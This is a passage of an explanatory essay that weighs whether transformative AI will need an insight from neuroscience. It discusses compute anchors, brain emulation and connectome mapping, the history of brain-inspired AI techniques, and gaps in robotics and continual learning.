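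Yudkowsky's example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and expected strong AI when supercomputers reached that speed, around 2010. They reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky compares this reasoning to expecting AGI as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses. That comparison is absurd because brains and computers use energy so differently, and he thinks comparing their operations per second is absurd because they also use computation so differently.

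The analogy is a good argument against any claim that AI will need the same amount of compute as a brain. It is a weaker argument against any use of compute in forecasts, because scaling laws relate training compute to performance and no comparable law makes 20 watts a threshold. Yudkowsky also suspected in 2021 that the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have changed the design since then, so nobody has tested that exact prediction, but models with closely related designs have improved far beyond GPT-3.

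The best answer to him is Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, which gives up on precision. Karnofsky agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra's model describes. He thinks the model is useful for showing when even a very wasteful method will become affordable, because by then somebody will probably have used that method or found a cheaper one. On this basis he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

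Yudkowsky had anticipated this and replied that the bound holds only if the wasteful method would work. This is a fair objection to the lower anchors, which assume that networks trained like today's can learn whatever matters. It is weaker against the evolution anchor, since evolution did produce intelligence. But the 10⁴¹ FLOP estimate covers only the nervous systems, and a developer who also had to simulate the world they lived in could need far more.

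A soft upper bound allows for a biological insight without making one likely. Karnofsky says a breakthrough "perhaps inspired by neuroscience" could remove the need for such enormous training runs, but that he saw no particular reason to expect one within 15 years. Cotra's figures don't help in judging how likely such a breakthrough is, because they describe what happens without one.

### Is an algorithm all that is missing?

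If Carlsmith's central figure is right, AI developers have already trained models with more compute than a human brain uses while growing up, which is about 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, a third of that amount. Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022, or two and a half times as much as the brain. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, probably took more than 10²⁶, or over a hundred times as much. These comparisons don't show that hardware no longer limits AI, or that only the brain's algorithm is missing.

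The premise is plausible but not certain. If a brain does 10¹³ FLOP per second, it does 10²² FLOP in a lifetime, a total developers passed years ago. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the lifetime total is 10²⁶, about as much as recent training runs used. Carlsmith thinks the true rate is unlikely to exceed 10²¹ FLOP per second, but at that rate the total would be 10³⁰, ten thousand times more than those runs used.

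Byrnes accepts the conclusion and goes further. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a high-end gaming computer of the time with one graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, once programmers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. He thinks copying neurons one at a time would waste most of the calculation. For example, some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons only produce a steady rhythm, which a programmer can get from one line of code using a sine function. He also thinks Cotra counted inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted brain activity into computer operations before she multiplied by 1,000.

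Hardware fast enough to run such an AI could still take decades to train it. A 30-year upbringing at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second adds up to about 10²³ FLOP, which would take a single card running at that speed the same 30 years. Ten thousand cards could do it in about 28 hours if they could share the work perfectly. It is unclear whether they could, because some lessons have to come before others, and nobody knows whether copies of a brain-like learner could pool what each had learned.

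Byrnes's argument about efficiency is sensible, but it doesn't justify a figure as high as 75% for anyone who doubts his theory of the brain. He assumes that intelligence comes from a compact algorithm that programmers can understand and simplify. If the details of neurons matter more than he believes, his card would not be enough, and even a whole rack of them might not be.

A common objection is that evolution has already trained a child's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so the fair comparison for an AI's training would be much nearer 10⁴¹ FLOP than 10²⁴. The usual answer is that the genome is too small to hold a trained network's connections. But evolution could still have produced the brain's learning rules, large-scale wiring and rewards over that time.

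So the lifetime figure covers the computation needed to use the algorithm, but not to find it. A researcher who learns the algorithm from the brain, or works it out by thinking, avoids the computation evolution used, but one who has to search blindly may need a large part of it. Even if only an algorithm is missing, knowing that could therefore be almost no help in predicting when transformative AI will arrive.

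The comparison also doesn't show that the algorithm has to be new, because we can't tell from the size of an efficiency gap alone whether closing it takes engineering or a new idea. Suppose an AI trained with 10²⁶ FLOP still lacks some of what a person learns with 10²⁴. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, engineers would close this hundredfold gap in 2.6 years. They might not manage this, because the gains so far have come on things that models already do.

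The comparison also assumes that a person and an LLM have learned the same things. A trained LLM can answer questions about law, medicine and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no one learns to do in 32 years. It learns some of what people learn less efficiently than a brain does, but much of its training compute went into things that no single person learns.

The passing of the lifetime mark is therefore weak evidence for a missing idea. Cotra, who was forecasting AI built with existing methods, gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, and even that anchor's median was 10²⁸. So there was at least a 95% chance that PaLM would not transform the economy if existing methods will suffice, and close to a 100% chance if they won't. The likelihood ratio is at most about 1.05, which would raise a 50% credence in a missing idea to 51%.

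### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation avoids the search for an algorithm by copying the brain that evolution already produced. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, as a language model does when it learns from a diary to write like the person who kept it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will probably make one up. An emulation reproduces the brain processes that led to the outputs, so it would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

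Building one takes three steps:

1. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal, and ideally stimulate some of them to see how the others respond.
2. They preserve a brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome.
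3. They build a model with this wiring, adjust it to fit the recordings, and test it on activity it has not seen and in a real or simulated body.

Mapping has gone furthest. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 a team at the Janelia research campus and its partners published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which together have more than 160,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that several groups have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and are correcting the tracings.

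For mammals, researchers have mapped only pieces of the brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Its team had first recorded some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so this is a rare case where both wiring and activity were recorded in the same animal. A year earlier, teams at Harvard and Google had published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, whose images filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, images of a whole human brain would fill more than a thousand exabytes.

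Recording neurons' activity lags behind mapping their wiring. Microscopes can now follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, and nearly all of a larval zebrafish's brain, by a glow that tracks calcium inside the cells. This signal is too slow to show every spike. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They expect wiring maps to keep growing faster than recordings, so anyone who wants to emulate a large brain will have to infer what its neurons do from their structure.

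### What the wiring of a worm leaves out

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how hard that inference is. Its hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published their wiring in 1986. Forty years later, models that combine the wiring with a simulated body can reproduce particular behaviours, such as crawling towards food, but no model reproduces everything the worm does.

A wiring map shows which neurons connect and roughly how many synapses they share. It doesn't show how strong each synapse is, and it doesn't always show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. When it doesn't, a circuit of just ten connections could have any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns of excitation and inhibition. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the channels that control when a neuron fires, or the receptors that determine how it responds to a chemical. A single image of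 a dead brain can't show how its synapses change with experience, which is what an AI developer would most like to know.

Some of a worm's neural signals don't use the wiring. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton activated the neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals differed from what models of the anatomy had predicted, partly because neurons also release small proteins that drift to cells those neurons have no synapse with. So even a perfect map of the wiring would have led to wrong predictions for some pairs.

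Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, and colleagues modeled every neuron in the fly's map with the same simple firing rule and guessed from each neuron's chemistry whether it excites or inhibits others. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons the fly needs in order to start feeding. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system and set the unknown connection strengths by training it to detect motion. After training, many of the simulated neurons behaved like the real ones.

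The second result matters most for AI because a capable machine, unlike a faithful copy of a particular person, doesn't need that person's own synaptic strengths. Its builders could take only the architecture from a brain and find the strengths by training, which gets around much of what the map leaves out. But detecting motion is a fixed skill with an obvious score to train on. Nobody knows what score would teach a network with a human's wiring to think, and the wiring alone doesn't supply the brain's learning rule.

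### What a map would cost

The cost per neuron of mapping a connectome has fallen steeply. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it was about $16,500 for the original worm connectome, or some $5 million in all, and is about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. The next steps are still very large.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging it would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes five years. Correcting the software's tracings by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. The total cost therefore depends mainly on how much of the correction AI can do. If AI did 99% of it, the remaining human work would cost between $70 million and $210 million, less than the imaging.

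A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's and 2,500 times the volume. At the same rates, correction would cost $9 trillion to $26 trillion and imaging $500 billion to $750 billion. Mapping the whole brain for $1 billion would mean doing all the work for about one cent per neuron. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, may be cheaper and can label proteins that electron microscopes miss, but no one has yet used it to map a whole mammalian brain.

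According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers could plausibly emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. One model in Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts gives whole-brain emulation a 25% chance by 2050 and a median date of 2064. These dates deserve little confidence, because no one has emulated even a worm to an agreed standard, and the Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without the simulated human brain it once promised. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so more funding could speed it up a good deal.

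Maps and models of small brains could lead researchers to a biological insight long before anyone can copy a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) lists reverse-engineering evolution's solutions to hard computational problems as one use of brain models. With a working simulation of a fly or mouse brain, a researcher could change one learning rule at a time and see which abilities disappear. In living animals, that experiment would take years, if it were possible at all. This is a better reason for AI forecasters to follow connectomics than the prospect of copying a human brain.

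Human brain emulation can become affordable only if AI can trace billions of neurons almost without help, and probably design much of the microscopy and modelling too. An AI that can do all that can also do a large part of AI research. Unless AI progress stops just short of that point, transformative AI will probably arrive by another route before anyone can afford to copy a human brain.

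## How much AI has taken from neuroscience so far

The chance that brain research will be the first to supply a missing idea depends partly on how often it has supplied one before. Zador and colleagues write that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience", and that each began when someone drew a computational insight from a specific finding about the brain. Their examples include artificial neurons, convolutional networks and the attention mechanism in transformers.

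In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) examined an earlier version of this claim and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. Gershman studies the brain at Harvard, so this conclusion doesn't favor his own field.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as neuroscience. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a favourable review by researchers at DeepMind, includes psychology in its definition. A forecast about biological insight needs a narrower definition, because watching a rat press a lever or reflecting on how people solve sums doesn't involve studying a brain directly. The table applies the narrower definition to eight well-known advances.

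| Advance | Earlier knowledge of brains | What the inventors drew on | Influence on neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons (1943) | Neurons fire all-or-nothing and excite or inhibit each other | Those findings and formal logic | Basic unit of many brain models |
| Convolutional networks (1980) | Cells in visual cortex detect edges in small parts of the view | Those findings, plus an assumption that contradicts them | Leading models of visual cortex |
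| Backpropagation (1970s–1986) | Synapses change with experience | Calculus | A long search for an equivalent in the brain |
| Temporal-difference learning (1988) | Little about how neurons signal reward | Animal behaviour and a draughts program | Leading theory of dopamine |
| Experience replay (1992) | Hints that the hippocampus reactivates memories | The need to reuse costly trials | Models of replay in the hippocampus |
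| Attention (2014) and transformers (2017) | Selective attention, but not its mechanism | How people translate; faster training | Models of language areas and memory |
| Training on human feedback (2017) | Rewards shape behaviour | Reinforcement learning and statistics | Proposals only |
| Step-by-step reasoning (2022) | Almost nothing about how neurons carry out a chain of thought | People's habit of working in steps | Proposals only |

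### Neurons, filters and gradients

Artificial neurons are the strongest evidence for Zador and colleagues' argument. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts started from the fact that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, and showed that networks of such units can compute logical functions. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt gave the units adjustable weights and a rule for learning them.

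Convolutional networks also began with findings about the brain. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to a bar of light at a particular angle in a particular place. They later described cells that respond to the same bar anywhere in a somewhat larger area, and suggested that these cells pool signals from the simpler ones. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers of artificial versions of the two cell types, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this kind to read digits.

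Gershman objects that these networks assume identical copies of each detector across the whole image, which the recordings contradict. Hubel and Wiesel's cells differed in size, shape and layout, and some responded to both eyes while most responded to only one. But the assumption made the design practical because identical copies can share weights. A detector that covers 5 × 5 pixels fits into 576 positions on a 28 × 28 image, so it needs 25 weights if all the copies share them and 14,400 if they don't. Gershman is right that engineers didn't get weight sharing from the cat recordings, but they did get the alternation of detecting and pooling from them, so the networks still draw on a biological insight.

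Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, did not come from neuroscience. It applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through a network's layers. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970 to analyse rounding errors, and Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks a few years later. Hassabis and colleagues point out that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to see what it meant for intelligence. But David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who made it famous in 1986, warned that it was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". Researchers who insisted on biological realism would therefore have rejected it.

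Claims that neuroscience inspired an AI technique also need checking against what its inventors wrote. For example, Hassabis and colleagues trace dropout, which switches off random units during training, to the randomness with which real neurons fire. The full 2014 paper on dropout, by Nitish Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, instead cites a theory of why sexual reproduction evolved.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

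The history of temporal-difference learning is the most instructive of the eight, because both sides cite it as support. It starts in animal psychology, where Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn from surprise, with a cue gaining strength in proportion to the difference between the actual outcome and the one the animal expected. This explained why a rat that already expects a shock after a tone learns little about a light that comes on with the tone.

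The theory treated each trial as a single event, so it couldn't explain how an animal learns to respond to one cue because it precedes another. If a dog has learned that a bell means food, and a light then repeatedly comes on before the bell, the dog begins to salivate at the light even when no food follows. Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology, and Andrew Barto published a model of such effects in 1981. By 1988 Sutton had worked out the general method, in which a learner corrects each prediction using the next one instead of waiting for the final result. As in the earlier chess example, the error *δ* is the reward plus the discounted new estimate of future reward, minus the old estimate.

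The light becomes valuable because it leads to the bell, which is already valuable. Sutton also credited Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program, which drew nothing from biology. The program improved its evaluation of a position by using its evaluations of later positions.

Hassabis and colleagues call the method "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning. Gershman tests this by comparing the 1981 paper with a chapter that Sutton and Barto published in 1990. Both rely on largely the same animal data, but only the chapter contains the new algorithm. If the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, he argues, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. The difference by 1990 was that Sutton and Barto had clarified the engineering problem. This shows that the data weren't enough to produce the algorithm, but they were still useful because they gave Sutton and Barto a problem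 worth solving.

The neuroscience came afterwards. Wolfram Schultz's group was recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys, at first to study movement, and found that the cells responded to rewards in a puzzling way. They fired a burst when juice came without warning. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired in response to the light instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, they stopped firing at the moment it was due.

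Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski recognised the error signal *δ*. (Sejnowski is also a lead author of the 2026 claim about AI's origins.) Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discount, and the light itself comes without warning:

| Stage | *δ* at the light | *δ* when the juice is due | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst at the juice |
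| After learning | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Burst at the light only |
| Juice withheld | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Burst at the light, then a pause |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague described the match between dopamine activity and the prediction errors used in reinforcement learning in *Science* in 1997. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues showed that the dopamine signal can cause learning. They switched on rats' dopamine neurons just as an expected reward arrived, and the rats then learned about a redundant cue that they would otherwise have ignored. The theory still has critics, some of whom think dopamine helps animals look back for the causes of a reward.

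The same pattern has occurred since. In 2017 a DeepMind team found that agents learn better if they predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues found that individual dopamine neurons in mice differ in how optimistic their predictions are, as this method implies. In both cases the algorithm came first, and neuroscientists used it to decide what to look for. Temporal-difference learning therefore came from the study of animals, but not from the study of their neurons.

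### Memory, attention and reasoning

Experience replay has a similar chronology. An agent stores its past experiences and trains on random samples of them, which prevents the latest ones from overwriting what it learned earlier. DeepMind used the method in 2013 for a system that learned to play Atari games. Hassabis and colleagues write that the method was directly inspired by theories of the hippocampus, which seems to replay recent events to the cortex during sleep. However, DeepMind's 2013 paper credits Long-Ji Lin, who described experience replay in 1992 as a way to get more out of each trial. The clearest evidence of replay in sleeping rats came later, in 1994. DeepMind's 2015 paper in *Nature* calls the mechanism biologically inspired, so brain research may have encouraged the team to use an idea that engineers already had.

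Elastic weight consolidation, which a DeepMind team published in 2017, is a better example of recent influence. Neuroscientists had seen that some synapses grow when a mouse learns a skill and then stay enlarged while it learns others. The algorithm protects weights in much the same way. It adds a penalty to the loss for a new task:

loss = *L*_new + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

Here *w*ᵢ\* is a weight's value after the old task, *F*ᵢ measures how much the old task depends on it, and *λ* sets the strength of the protection. Hassabis and colleagues wrote in 2017 that this algorithm supported continual learning "at large scale". The finding about synapses led to a useful algorithm, but it did not solve continual learning. Nine years later, developers still freeze the weights of their language models before release.

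The most important case today is attention, because every leading language model uses it. Zador and colleagues trace attention to the principle that the cortex must give its limited processing to the inputs that matter. But a transformer doesn't save processing in this way. In the standard design it compares each fragment of text with every earlier one, or about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 fragments. In an email that Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Dzmitry Bahdanau recalled that the idea came from translation exercises at school, where you look back and forth between two texts. Yoshua Bengio suggested the name "attention". The transformer's designers wanted a network that could train on many fragments in parallel.

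They also had little to copy. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, notes that neuroscientists generally don't understand how attention works at the level of single neurons. Hassabis and colleagues have a stronger case that neuroscience inspired networks that examine an image in a series of glimpses, as primates do, but transformers don't descend from those networks.

Training on human feedback combines reinforcement learning with statistics. People compare two answers, and a model learns a reward *r* for each so that the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A)). An answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying method for ranking things from paired comparisons in 1952. Reinforcement learning goes back to animal psychology, but the new part, learning rewards from comparisons,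 doesn't come from the study of the brain.

Step-by-step reasoning came from ordinary self-observation, which requires no laboratory. Jason Wei and colleagues, who popularised the technique in a 2022 paper, asked readers to consider their own thoughts as they solve a mathematics problem. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, likewise describes it as an attempt to emulate human reasoning. Gros considers it unclear whether human thought works in the same way.

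Gros wants neuroscientists to borrow from AI by testing whether principles from generative AI also operate in the brain. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) say that machine learning had set off a "minor revolution" in neuroscience. Other writers claim only a resemblance. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), for example, say that attention and pretraining "mirror" processes in the brain, which could be true even if the inventors of those methods took nothing from neuroscience.

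Citations roughly measure how much AI has drawn from other fields. Morgan Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, traced references between fields from 1950 onwards and found that modern AI papers draw most strongly on mathematics and computer science. But citation counts understate older influences, because researchers don't cite McCulloch and Pitts each time they use an artificial neuron.

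### Removing the biology

Inventors can be wrong about why their designs work, so experiments that remove the brain-inspired part are better evidence than their recollections. AlexNet's designers made neighbouring units suppress one another, as real neurons do, and reported that this reduced errors by more than a percentage point. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman tested a deeper network with and without this feature. The suppression gave no benefit and used more memory, and designers soon dropped it.

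The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has been tested much more thoroughly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took three principles from the brain: a hierarchy of areas, different speeds at different levels, and feedback connections. Their program has a fast module that updates its state several times while the state of a slow module stays fixed. The slow module then updates once, using the result, and gives the fast one a new context. After a few rounds, the program reads its answer from the slow state. With only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, it scored 40.3% on the first version of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

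ARC Prize, which runs the test, examined where that score came from in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It approximately reproduced the result, measuring 32% on hidden puzzles, then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points, and some of the remaining gap may be due to the original's greater use of compute. An outer loop that feeds the program's provisional answer back in for correction mattered much more, and a single round of correction added 13 points. Wang and colleagues had linked this training procedure to brain rhythms too, but ARC Prize notes that the loop resembles the Universal Transformer, an older machine-learning design.

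Jolicoeur-Martineau, at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal, then removed the biological reasoning altogether. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network for both jobs. In her account, the slow state is simply the current answer and the fast state is the working that leads to it. With 7 million weights it scored 44.6% on the same ARC-AGI puzzles. Her tests on very hard Sudokus show what each change contributed:

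| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% |
| … with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| … with one state instead of two | 71.9% |
| … with seven states | 77.6% |
| … with the original training shortcut | 56.5% |

The last row most weakens the biological argument. Wang and colleagues calculated each correction from only the final steps of the computation, partly because they thought a brain could plausibly do the same. A model trained with ordinary backpropagation through a full round of steps solved 31 percentage points more of the puzzles.

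The idea of different speeds has done better than the rest. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, got rid of the second state and still beat the Tiny Recursive Model by 3.8 points on Sudoku. They did it by making parts of the one remaining state change at different rates:

*s* ← (1 − *a*)*s* + *a* · (new output)

The fastest parts have *a* = 1 and keep none of their earlier content, while the slowest have *a* = 1/49 and keep 54% of theirs after 30 updates. The program reads its answer only from the slower half. Glass and colleagues think this helps by discouraging memorisation. However, they cite earlier machine-learning networks with several timescales, so an engineer could have arrived at the idea without studying the brain.

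The evidence from language models is even weaker. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 730 million weights with and without separate fast and slow states, holding compute and data fixed. The extra state improved three of ten test scores by more than a point and worsened three others, including a mathematics score that fell from 29.2% to 22.0%. Both states shared one module, so two separate modules might do better. *Mimir* (2026), a language model with fewer than 2 billion weights, uses two modules and runs the fast one three times for each run of the slow one.

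In one computer vision experiment, borrowing from neuroscience made networks more robust. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) replaced the first layers of convolutional networks with a fixed model of V1, the first area of the visual cortex. The model has filters that detect stripes, with angles and widths drawn from measurements of real cells, followed by two types of simulated cell and random noise like that of real neurons. The rest of the network trains as usual. On a combined test of ordinary image damage and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes chosen to fool a network, the new networks beat the originals by 18% and the best existing defences by 3%.

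Researchers have since disagreed about whether the biological details matter. According to *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing or altering any component of the V1 model reduces its resistance to attack, though it remains more resistant than an ordinary network. But *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports much higher resistance using a standard mathematical transform and simple random noise, without data from primates. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the biological details matter, based on tests with ordinary image damage. The two 2023 papers could both be right, since a front end might need realistic filters to cope with blur and fog but only noise and a suitable transform to resist attacks.

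The approach remains a research topic. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends it by modeling the stages of visual processing before the cortex. By then, the top models on RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant image classifiers, mostly relied on millions of synthetic images and training against attacks.

### What rate of contribution this suggests

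Of the eight advances in the table, two came from findings about the brain: artificial neurons and convolutional networks. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn this record into a probability. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a short record never gives 0% or 100%. With two successes in eight, the chance that the next major idea comes from brain research is (2 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 30%. Hassabis and colleagues would also count temporal-difference learning and experience replay, which would raise the chance to 50%. But both clear successes date from 1980 or earlier. None of the five advances that came entirely after 1980 is a clear success, and zero in five gives 1/7, or about 14%.

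A fair estimate from the record is 10% to 30% for biological insight as defined here. The estimate is rough because eight famous advances are not a random sample. A longer list that included mixture of experts, better optimisers and the other sources of recent efficiency gains would give a lower figure.

Neuroscience could also contribute more in the future than it has so far. A missing idea matters only if existing methods fall short, and in that case machine-learning researchers will already have failed to find it by their usual means, so the ideas they found easily are a poor guide to it. Zador and colleagues add that neuroscientists can now record from thousands of neurons at once, switch chosen cells on and off, and consult a complete wiring diagram of a fly's brain. Hubel and Wiesel, by contrast, worked with one electrode. An insight that neuroscientists have already published may also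 need more compute to show its value, as the convolutional network did before 2012.

Other changes mean that the historical record overstates how much AI is likely to gain from neuroscience now. When McCulloch and Pitts wrote, there was no field of machine learning to compete with the brain as a source of ideas. Today a very large community of machine learning researchers, helped by AI agents, can test an idea in days. Gershman also doubts that better measurements produce principles by themselves, because researchers have to know what kind of structure they are looking for. For example, Schultz had recorded monkeys' dopamine neurons signalling prediction errors for years before anyone recognised the pattern, and the people who did already knew the algorithm.

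## What brains do that AI systems still cannot

AI's past use of ideas from neuroscience bears on only one of the forecast's two factors. The other is the probability that existing methods fall short, and the best evidence for this is what brains do easily and AI systems do badly. Zador and colleagues name three such abilities: acting in the physical world, learning after training ends, and working with little data and energy. Each gap supports the case for a biological insight only if ordinary engineering can't close it and AI can't transform the economy without closing it.

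### Physical skill

At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. But Fung points out in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that no robot can reliably do the laundry. Laundry is harder for robots because a shirt changes shape whenever something picks it up, which makes it less predictable than a running track.

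Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models write the code that moves a simulated humanoid. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A separate controller keeps the robot balanced. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the best of the nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine could steer the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they racked five dishes in total. The main weakness was grasping. Whenever the robot managed to move a box to a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms.

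Systems built for robots are better at handling objects. On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model behind the 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz, where the robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. If the 96% applies to single brackets and the errors are independent, the robot would fill a tray of 20 without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). Warehouse robots already in commercial use succeed more than 99% of the time, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), but their work is simpler. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% of failures to be difficult to eliminate, and its head of robotics, Carolina Parada, says that developers have to choose between accuracy on particular tasks and the ability to do many (UA.News, *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for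 robots*).

Robots are also slow, typically taking three to ten times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain think this matters less than it seems, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. At a third of human speed, it would do 83% of the work a person does in an eight-hour shift, but at a tenth of human speed it would do only 25%. They think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without retraining.

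Performance is improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 46.1 out of 100 on the humanoid test (with partial credit), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Claude Fable rose from 29.1 to 57.5 between versions 5.1 and 5.2. In July, the previous Gemini Robotics model screwed in a light bulb in 36% of attempts and tied a trash bag in 44%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the new version's success rates are 30% to 100% higher, depending on the task, which would raise a 36% success rate to between 47% and 72%.

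This trend warrants caution for two reasons. First, averages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* (Understanding Robots) found that GPT-6 Astra briefly led a benchmark of 42 robot tasks because many rewarded general knowledge, even though it struggled with precise movements. The second reason is the field's forecasting record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of forecasts, including a Wall Street analyst's statement in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away.

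Zador and colleagues look for a remedy in how animals' bodies and brains evolved together. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, and springy tendons help control movement. They also want robots to learn by predicting the results of their own actions, much as LeCun's world models do, and to have layers of control like an animal's. In people, for example, the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves takes about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to be involved. The cerebellum slowly recalibrates this reflex when someone gets new glasses.

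Layered control does help robots. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. However, Rodney Brooks was already building robots with layered control in the 1980s, so using the design now takes no new discovery about the brain. Engineering is also bringing better touch. Google's training included 5,000 hours of touch data from robots handling objects, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Even small software changes can have large effects. In a Robocurve experiment described by Laurente-Ticong, GPT-6 Astra had to make robot arms stand three bottles upright. After new tools let it send several commands at a time, its successes rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes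 to 4.

### Learning after training

Doctors keep learning from their patients, but conversations with users don't change a released LLM's weights. Few tests measure how much this matters. Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains that everyone talks about how smart AI agents are but not about how much they learn.

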